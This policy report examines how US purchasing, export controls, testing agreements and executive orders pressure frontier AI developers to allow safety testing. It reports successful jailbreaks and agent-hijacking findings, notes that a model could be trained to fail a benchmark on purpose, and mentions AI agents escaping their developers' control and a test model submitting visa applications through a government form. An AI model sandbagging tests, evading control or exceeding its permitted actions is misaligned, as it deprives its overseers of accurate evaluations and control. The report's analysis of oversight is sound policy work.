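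In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification programme, CMMC. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that the Pentagon would keep self-assessments and drop the planned requirement for outside certification. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) says the Pentagon suspended the phase because government research suggested that the requirement would drive many businesses out of defence work, and officials estimated the cost for small businesses at more than $7 billion. The suspension was still in place on August 31, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

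The Pentagon was relying on self-attestation again, seven years after an audit had shown it to be unreliable. The effort still did some good. Alspach (2026) notes in *CMMC* that contractors must still meet the existing duties to protect sensitive information. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents already had the certificate or were still working towards it. The survey came from Redspin, which sells these assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors.

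Civilian agencies followed a similar course with software. After Russian hackers entered federal networks through an update to a widely used program from SolarWinds, President Biden ordered new security rules in May 2021. In September 2022 OMB told agencies to obtain a statement from each software producer that it followed NIST's secure development practices. The government published a standard form in March 2024. In January 2026 OMB withdrew the general requirement, which made the form optional and left each agency to decide what assurance it wanted.

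### What a false statement costs

Without inspections, the government depends on penalties for lying. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person, often an employee, can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This helps when officials cannot inspect every supplier, because employees know what their company has failed to do.

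Recoveries have been modest. *The November 2026 Deadline Is Real* (2026), from Pacific CMMC Intelligence, a newsletter for defence contractors, puts cybersecurity settlements at $52 million in the last fiscal year. That is about $670 for each of the 78,085 suppliers the Pentagon planned to audit, less than a twentieth of the yearly cost of a self-assessment. The average understates the threat to any one company, since a single case can be ruinous, but a supplier that thinks detection is unlikely may still save money by signing first and fixing its systems later.

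The Act also applies only if a statement is precise enough for a court to find it false. For example, an AI developer could certify that it gave government testers a model, including a version without safeguards, 30 days before release. A prosecutor could check that against records. A promise to follow responsible safety practices would be much harder to disprove and would give the buyer less information.

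### Accessible technology

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy computers, software and other information technology that people with disabilities can use. It doesn't apply to private buyers, but Tillipman argues that it changed what they could buy. Suppliers selling to agencies had to document how far each product met the standard. Other public bodies and large companies then began asking for the same documents. Making every copy accessible was cheaper for suppliers than maintaining separate federal and commercial versions.

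Weak encryption spread in the same way in the 1990s, so a condition can spread through a product line whether it improves or weakens the product. Accessibility features had the advantage of rarely bothering customers who did not need them.

Tillipman describes this process but doesn't measure it. Other laws and demand from disabled customers also encouraged accessible design, so it can't be attributed to the purchasing rule alone. The comparison with AI works best where government and private customers use the same model. If a developer builds a special model for the government, tests of that model may reveal little about the one it sells to everyone else.

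### Green buildings

Simcoe and Toffel measured this kind of spread in construction in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014). They studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED). LEED is a private certification scheme that awards points for features such as water efficiency and bicycle racks. The cities' policies placed no duty on private developers.

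Cities that adopt green policies tend to be larger, richer and more environmentally minded, so comparing them with all other cities would mislead. The researchers matched each adopting city with cities of similar size and a similar share of Toyota Prius hybrids among registered cars, a rough measure of how much residents care about the environment. This left 26 adopting cities and 180 comparison cities, with data from 2001 to 2008. After matching, the two groups also looked similar in income, education and votes on environmental measures.

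Private developers in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more LEED buildings a year than those in the comparison cities. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30 per cent increase, but they compare the yearly gain with an average of 7.4 registrations per city over the whole period, so the percentage is only a rough guide. In neighbouring cities that had no such policy, private registrations were 12 per cent higher than in those cities' own comparison group. Planning offices in the neighbouring cities had no new policy to promote, so favourable treatment by a city's own officials can't explain the increase there.

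A second test compared the trend in each city before and after adoption. The trend clearly accelerated in neighbouring cities, but the increase in the adopting cities was not statistically significant. The small sample of 26 adopting cities may explain this, but the result still makes the 30 per cent figure less certain.

The researchers also asked why private builders followed. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been stronger where residents already cared about the environment, but it wasn't. The effect also wasn't weaker in large cities, which already had plenty of competition, as it should have been if the policies had worked by forcing down suppliers' prices.

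The remaining explanation was that architects and contractors saw little point in training for LEED before developers wanted green buildings, while developers hesitated until enough trained people were available. City contracts gave the professionals a reason to start training. The number who had passed the LEED examination grew by about 22 per cent more in cities that adopted green policies, though this estimate was weakly significant. The researchers then used green policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away to isolate the effect of having more trained professionals nearby. More professionals led to more private LEED buildings, and each additional building led about three more professionals to qualify.

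AI testing may face a similar deadlock. Few outside firms will invest in the skills and computers needed to audit a frontier model unless they expect developers to hire them, and developers can say there are too few competent auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that government purchasing could speed the growth of an auditing market, though it does not expect purchasing alone to address the risks fully. It also recommends that agencies require frontier developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks, which would give insurers a reason to want audits too.

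Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where the government buys little. Federal, state and local governments accounted for 26 per cent of spending on maintenance and repair construction, far more than federal agencies' share of spending on frontier AI. Certified buildings also earned rents 3 to 5 per cent higher, while the additional design work and documentation cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project. No comparable evidence shows that customers pay more for a model because outsiders tested it. The study found that LEED certification spread, but it did not measure whether the additional certified buildings saved energy, so the size of the environmental benefit remains open.

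### Hiring by federal contractors

The longest-running of these conditions concerned employment. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965, required federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a yearly plan for each workplace. It also had to identify jobs in which it employed fewer minority workers than expected from the local supply of qualified people, and make good-faith efforts to close the gap.

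In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) used employment records from 1978 to 2004 to measure the effect on Black workers. Firms won their first federal contracts at different times, so Miller compared the racial make-up of their workplaces before and after that date with the trend in workplaces that never had a contract. The main analysis covered 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped.

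The Black share of employees in these workplaces showed no unusual trend before the first contract. It rose from about 13.5 per cent by about 0.8 percentage points in the five years after that contract, and then by another 0.8 points in the five years after the firm's last contract, when the duty no longer applied.

Miller thinks employers had improved how they found and assessed applicants, for example by training personnel staff or building links with schools and employment agencies, and had no reason to drop those methods when the contract ended. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. But the hope of future contracts can't easily explain the increase, because former contractors were no more likely to win another contract than firms that had never had one, and the increase was just as large among former contractors that never won another.

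The effect is more surprising because enforcement was light. Officials reviewed about 1 per cent of covered workplaces in 2004. By 2001 the government had barred only 43 companies from contracts under the order, out of more than 500,000 that had been contractors since 1972. It later readmitted about 60 per cent of them, typically after nine and a half months.

Light enforcement may have stopped working. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, found that coming under the order between 2001 and 2014 had no positive effect on the Black share of a firm's employees. At audited workplaces, they found that complying with the rules as written did not meaningfully change the workforce. The Census Bureau's version of the paper reports that even audits of randomly chosen firms made no difference.

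Of the contractors selected for review in 2015, 85 per cent failed to submit their plans within the required 30 days, according to *Criticism of OFCCP won't give contractors any satisfaction*, the law firm Constangy's summary of a report by Congress's auditors. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The two studies overlap by only a few years, so both could be right about most of their own periods. Together they suggest that a contract condition can have lasting effects if it leads a company to build something useful, but that it can also turn into form-filling. An AI developer might set up a strong testing team to win a federal contract and keep the team afterwards. Another might write the required test report and release the same model it would have released anyway. An agency that checks only for the report could not tell the two developers apart.

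### Which conditions worked

The conditions that worked best had a standard that testers could measure products against. FIPS laboratories could find a faulty random number generator and make the supplier fix it, while Orange Book evaluators and suppliers argued for years about what the book's wording meant. Tests of AI models fall in between. A tester can count how many simulated computer networks a model breaks into, but there is no agreed number at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. The benchmark for covered frontier models is also classified, so developers know less about what will count against them than IBM did in 1984.

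Independent testers helped when there were enough of them. That should be easier to arrange for AI than for defence contracting, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while defence has tens of thousands of firms to inspect. But the government does need testers who can start as soon as a model is ready. The long FIPS queue shows that a small office can fall far behind even with only a few hundred products to review.

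Penalties mattered less consistently. Miller found a lasting effect when the government almost never barred anyone, while the later study found none, even among audited firms. The False Claims Act can deter a supplier from lying about whether it ran a test, but it does not ensure that the test is good.

The biggest difference between these cases and frontier AI is the number of willing suppliers. If an architect or builder refuses a city's conditions for a green library, many others will take the job, but an agency that insists on testing a frontier model has only a few developers to choose from.

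## Early government access to unreleased models

The US government first tried to learn about unreleased frontier models by ordering developers to report on them. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from it. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or planning to, had to report to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days.

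A developer had to describe its training plans, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and share the results of its red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The government learned about security and capability only from the developer's own account, and the reporting requirement did not entitle officials to test a model themselves.

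Developers could not decline to report, so the requirement was regulation, but it depended on an executive order that the next president could cancel. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The voluntary testing agreements that the Commerce Department had signed while the order was in force remained in place.

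### The testing agreements

The first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. They gave NIST, the parent agency of what was then the AI Safety Institute, access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out the other frontier developers.

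The Commerce Department partly dealt with the second weakness on May 5, 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the five agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. Developers "frequently" supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which suggests they don't always do so.

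NIST's announcement does not mention a right for CAISI to publish its findings or a requirement that developers give notice before withdrawing. A spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Governments generally use these to record cooperation that neither side intends to enforce in court. If a developer stopped sending models, CAISI's main recourse would probably be to object.

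In return, the developers got a single point of contact in the government for AI testing and free work by specialists who might find faults before customers did. They may also have wanted to avoid stricter requirements. Axios notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. But that threat can't be the whole explanation, because negotiations with three large companies must have begun well before those reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic had signed under a different president.

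By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if they all took place after the first agreements. The centre had little money and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year. In April its new director, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days. The replacement resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still acting director.

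### What the tests found

NIST gives the number of evaluations without listing the models, but some results are public. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had received before its release. The American team tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. In most cases the jailbreaks worked, and the model gave answers it should have withheld.

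The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1. It solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best older model used for comparison solved 35 per cent. The report appeared about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale, and the institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Neither report included a recommendation on whether the developer should release its model, and the institutes had no power to stop a release.

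A less formal exchange had a clearer effect. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This is OpenAI's own account of a success, but it had little reason to invent a serious fault in its product.

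CAISI's harshest published findings concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no agreement with it. An evaluation from the same month compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by testers. CAISI could run the models without asking DeepSeek because their weights were public, and the results were welcome to an administration that wanted foreign customers to choose American AI. A developer that lends CAISI an unreleased model can expect gentler publicity, which is part of the reason it agrees to lend.

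### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a second route to early access and put the NSA in charge of its central decision. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. By August 1, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting other offices, had to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
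2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that definition.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
4. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.
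5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to help them strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

Developers choose whether to take part, but Tillipman points out that the NSA director can designate a model even if its developer never asked. The order gives developers no right they could enforce in court, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

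Some in the industry had asked for 14 days before the government cut the May draft's 90 days to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials who must be consulted.

Thirty days may delay a developer less than it seems, because the period ends when trusted partners receive the model rather than when the public does. Anthropic had already released its first Mythos model only to selected organisations, so that they could look for weaknesses in software. A developer that already plans a limited release like this waits longer only if the government's access pushes back the later public launch. The order also sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part.

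The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would not be covered. CAISI's agreements are broad enough to let it test such a model, however. The order does offer developers customers by directing CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

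The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only the section that sets out this process. It left the government's existing powers under other laws in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On June 12 Anthropic received what it called an export control directive to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the company said the government had given no specific details of its concern, but it understood that officials believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according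 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the government did not publish it.

The two sides reached an agreement on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Johnson reported in CyberScoop that the models would return with new guardrails and with classifiers (programs that screen for forbidden requests and answers) to deal with jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

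In 18 days, the government got a developer to change how a model behaves by withdrawing permission to serve foreign customers and restoring it in exchange for safeguards. Nearly two years of testing agreements had left such changes to the developer's discretion. The withdrawal put far more pressure on the company than the loss of a $200 million contract, because it stopped sales of the company's best products everywhere.

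The episode also gave developers less reason to cooperate. Anthropic had signed a testing agreement in 2024 and praised the June order, but neither prevented the action against it. A developer might still want officials to test a model early, so that they raise any alarm before customers depend on the product. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action will affect companies' willingness to comply with the June order.

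### A framework that only participants may read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Semafor reported that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the morning of August 4, when officials were due to brief them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would give details only to companies taking part. Axios expected it to set rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property, but could not find out whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished.

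Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records and sued to get them. In September the government released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reports that officials blacked out almost everything except the names of some people involved. Marcus is a prominent critic of the AI industry, but the redacted pages are public.

Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, because developers who knew the questions in a hacking benchmark could train a model to pass, or to fail deliberately and so avoid being covered. Tillipman accepts that argument for the questions, but not for the standard or for the way a developer might challenge a designation. A company left out of the August briefing has to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it hasn't read.

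About a week after the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The centre was to continue testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who ordered the pause. Some officials complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to ABC News.

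In October the administration also planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

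The pause matters for bargaining because customers and rivals can read a published evaluation, which gives the developer a reason to fix a fault even when no contract or law requires it. If only officials know the result, a developer that ignores it has only the government's reaction to fear, and has to guess what that will be.

### Tillipman's three routes from voluntary to compulsory

Tillipman expects purchasing to turn voluntary testing into a condition of federal business, and sets out three ways this could happen.

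The June framework is not based on a statute. Congress could write a purchasing rule, as it did for accessible technology. That would be the most open route, because legislators would debate the rule and anyone could read it, but also the slowest.

The executive branch could act formally through its own buying rules. A president signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget turns it into guidance, and agencies turn the guidance into contract clauses. This has already happened with a 2025 order against "woke AI". The Energy Department now treats compliance with the resulting principles as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and warns that it may terminate a contract over a breach. A national security memorandum that President Trump signed on June 5, 2026 goes further by telling defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that show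 a pattern of conduct that conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies. This applies even if the firm is only a subcontractor.

The third route is informal and needs no new rule. An official running an individual purchase could give bidders credit for taking part in the framework, or consider participation when judging whether a bidder is responsible enough to receive a contract. A main contractor could also require the developer whose model it uses to take part. Tillipman thinks buyers will want to do this for the same reasons they came to rely on FedRAMP certificates.

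The best evidence that this was happening would be a solicitation in which an agency asks for pre-release testing. The contract terms that Tillipman cites contain no such request. They concern political neutrality, general conduct and the security of ordinary computer systems. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an agency has asked for testing since June, and some defence purchases are secret. TechTarget, describing the order for business readers, said nobody knew whether the review would stay voluntary in practice for companies bidding for federal contracts.

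Some indirect support comes from *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), which reported in August that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to keep getting federal contracts, so they evidently thought the two were connected. The June 5 memorandum would also let an agency punish a developer for refusing a test, if officials decided that the refusal conflicted with the memorandum's policies. It calls for AI systems that are reliable and controllable, and an official could argue that an untested model is neither.

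The framework's secrecy makes the prediction less likely to come true. An agency can ask bidders whether they take part, but a losing bidder could fairly complain that it lost points over a scheme it wasn't allowed to read. Tillipman notes that a legal challenge could contest the visible terms of a purchase but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them. Cautious contracting officers may prefer to avoid such a dispute.

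Six months is too short to judge early access, since FedRAMP took 11 years to go from guidance to statute. But when the government wanted something from a frontier developer in those months, it usually used other tools. It used an export control to change Fable and, in October, only an announcement. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on October 9 that the White House had taken a more active stance after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. One of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form.

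The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies must report and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation. But its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Companies again had a duty to report to the government, 21 months after it had revoked the last one, but the new duty began only after an incident.

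Tillipman is probably right that developers cooperate partly because the government is an important customer. The events of 2026 suggest they have even more reason to fear it as a regulator with wide discretion. If so, a developer that sold nothing to the government would feel much of the same pressure, and purchasing explains less of their cooperation than Tillipman thinks.

Tillipman would rather have CAISI run the process. The centre would publish a common method and accredit outside assessors, who would share the testing. The NSA would contribute its knowledge of threats in a confidential annex. Splitting the work would avoid giving one office early copies of every covered model, which would make that office an obvious target for spies. CAISI could not do this on its budget of $10 million a year without help from Congress.

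### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

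The accord contained no dates, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

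A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since nothing fixes when the audit must end. Companies hire their own auditors, as they do in financial accounting. Regulators and shareholder lawsuits give financial auditors reasons to resist pressure from clients, but AI auditors have no comparable protection yet. Even so, six of the richest companies in the industry now need auditors at the same time. Similar demand persuaded architects to train for green building certificates, and here it could help create a profession that government buyers would later rely on.

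The companies face some pressure to keep these promises, but it is vague. No contract depends on them, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News. The accord refers to future "laws or regulations", so a company that ignores it strengthens the case for a law. Breaking a public promise may also count as deception under American consumer protection law. It is easy to check whether a company hired an auditor by December 31, but whether its "controls" are adequate is a matter of opinion. Every signatory also knows how suddenly the Commerce Department acted against Fable, although officials have not threatened to do the same to a company that misses a deadline.

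The accord also differs from the June order in what it calls for. Auditors hired by a company may help it behave more safely, but the government gets no access to the model unless the company or the auditor chooses to share what they find.

### Britain's access without a large market

The British government buys far less AI than the American one and does not control exports of the leading chips or models, but its AI Security Institute has tested many of the same models. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" for safety research. That November, at a summit Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should test new models before release.

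Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had yet to let the institute test models before release. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected that companies could not go through a separate process in every country. The companies had set no dates for keeping their promises, and Britain had no contract or licence to withhold if they delayed.

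Access improved later that year, when the institute joined the American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By September 2025 OpenAI was describing much deeper cooperation. It had given the British testers versions of its models without some safeguards, unpublished details of how the safeguards worked, and the internal reasoning of a model that monitors for misuse. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic published a similar account that month, saying that a jailbreak found by the British team had led it to redesign part of its defences.

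The British institute gets access mainly by offering skilled labour. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the institute's, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million a year. That money lets the institute hire researchers whom developers might otherwise have hired, and it also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. In the simple bargaining model, good testers reduce c, the cost of meeting the condition, because a developer benefits from learning of a serious flaw before criminals do. If the reports are useful enough, c falls below zero and the developer should accept even when the government offers nothing else.

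Britain has a little to offer AI companies as a customer and host. In 2025 the government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services, and OpenAI's also covered investment in data centres. These may have helped the institute get access to models, but it had tested both companies' models before either memorandum existed.

Offering skilled help is a good way to get access, but it gives the tester no say over what the developer does next. The institute can't delay a release, and a developer in a hurry can send a model late or not at all. Its access may also depend on US government decisions. The British government did not reply when Axios asked in August 2026 whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners under the American framework.

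## Civilian purchasing terms for language models

Since 2024, American civilian agencies have written more and more detailed terms for buying AI. Suppliers must document their models, and the newest terms let the government test a model it has bought. None of these terms requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, and one draft would have limited the safeguards a supplier could keep.

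### From risk rules to "unbiased AI"

In the autumn of 2024, under President Biden, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum on buying AI. It focused on systems that could affect people's rights or safety and directed agencies to get from their suppliers the documents they needed to manage those risks. OMB's guidance that year also encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask for test results, including those from red-teaming.

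The Trump administration replaced the memorandum on April 3, 2025, as part of a drive to speed up federal use of AI. Agencies must now favour American products and stop suppliers from training commercial models on government data without permission. A companion memorandum defines "high-impact" AI as systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health or critical infrastructure.

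Both administrations classified AI mainly by how an agency would use it. A frontier model that could help someone attack a power grid would not count as high-impact if an agency used it only to summarise letters. This makes sense for protecting the public from bad official decisions, but it gives agencies little reason to test a model for dangerous abilities.

OMB's next memorandum, issued on December 11, 2025, carried out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It set two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that agencies buy: "truth-seeking", which covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality". Agencies must write both into new contracts.

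### The Energy Department's payment condition

The Department of Energy turned the December memorandum into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, but excludes national security systems and, for now, the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

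The attached clause requires suppliers to test their own systems for political and demographic bias. One method is the "prompt pair", in which a tester asks the same question twice, changing only a detail such as the name of a political party, and compares the answers. Suppliers must give the government a summary of the results on request.

Two other duties have more to do with safety. At the government's request, a supplier must describe any "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing performed" and the safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. It must also give advance written notice of material changes to those policies that are likely to affect the safety, accuracy or neutrality of what the government receives. But the clause sets no standard for the red-teaming, and a supplier that had done none could truthfully say so.

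The letter separately requires "validation testing for accuracy, bias, security vulnerabilities, and operational robustness" before the department deploys a system. By then the developer may have been selling the same model to other customers for months.

If a supplier breaches either the neutrality principles or the transparency duties, the department must first give it notice and time to fix the problem. If the supplier still does not fix it, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or end the contract.

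The clause calls these duties "material", a word that also matters under the False Claims Act. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) thinks OMB chose similar wording in its December memorandum to make claims under the Act easier to prove. Private persons filed 1,297 new cases under the Act in fiscal 2025. However, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government cannot make a duty material merely by labelling it so. A lower court later found a breach immaterial because the government had kept buying after learning of it. An agency would therefore weaken any later case if it kept using a model while knowing that the supplier was withholding its red-team results.

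### Three versions of the General Services Administration's clause

GSA can spread a contract term further than the Energy Department can, because many agencies buy through its contracts. GSA published a first draft of its AI clause on March 6, 2026, a revised draft on June 17 and a final text at the end of September.

The table below draws on the March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and on Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), which compares the two drafts. For the final clause, it relies on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

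| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI sold to the government or used by a contractor in its work | Language models that process government data | Language models the government is buying |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but the government must reveal its methods if it acts against a supplier over bias | Right kept |
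| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within seven days | Within seven days, with leeway in emergencies | Within seven days |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every provider of the AI | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes set out in the contract | See below |
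| Refusals under supplier policy | Forbidden | Ban removed | See below |

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation. An agency normally changes its purchasing regulation through formal rulemaking, with publication and public comment. A class deviation lets it depart from the existing regulation for a whole category of contracts before that process is complete. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, although contracting officers could use it sooner and decide whether to add it to existing contracts. Will explains that the clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. GSA took two rounds of comments on the drafts, which gave outsiders more influence than a deviation requires. But a future administrator could rewrite or cancel the clause far more easily than a regulation.

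### Lawful use and refusals

The March draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", the kind of term the Pentagon was then demanding from Anthropic. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would override any conflicting terms of service from the supplier.

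The same draft also required safety information, which could conflict with its ban on refusals. Suppose an agency's security team asks a model to write working attack code to test the agency's own network. The model could do it, but the supplier's filter blocks the request because company policy forbids writing attack code for anyone. Under the ban on refusals, the supplier would have to switch off the filter for that agency. Because this would weaken a guardrail, another paragraph would require the supplier to notify the government within seven days and describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier had evaluated it and any possible harm, even though the government's own contract had forced the supplier to make the change.

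An agency might reasonably want both. The security team's request is lawful and useful, and officials may not want a company deciding which lawful work they can do. They would also want to know when a model became easier to misuse. But everyone else at the agency would have the weaker filter too, and so would an intruder with a stolen password.

The March draft said that suppliers need not retrain a model or alter its weights. Baker Botts therefore reads the ban as aimed at filters, restrictions on use and system prompts, the standing instructions a supplier gives a model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reaches a similar view. On that reading, a supplier that enforced its policy with a filter would have had to remove the filter, while one that enforced the same policy by training its model to refuse could have left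 the model alone. Suppliers would have had a reason to rely less on filters, which are easier to update than a model's training when someone finds a new way to misuse the model.

The ban could also have made answers less reliable. Baker Botts points out that suppliers make models refuse some questions because the models cannot answer them accurately. A supplier that removed those refusals might have breached the draft's own requirement that the system be truthful.

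GSA dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals in June, after strong criticism from industry. Jenner & Block reports that the revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only the features the supplier sold commercially.

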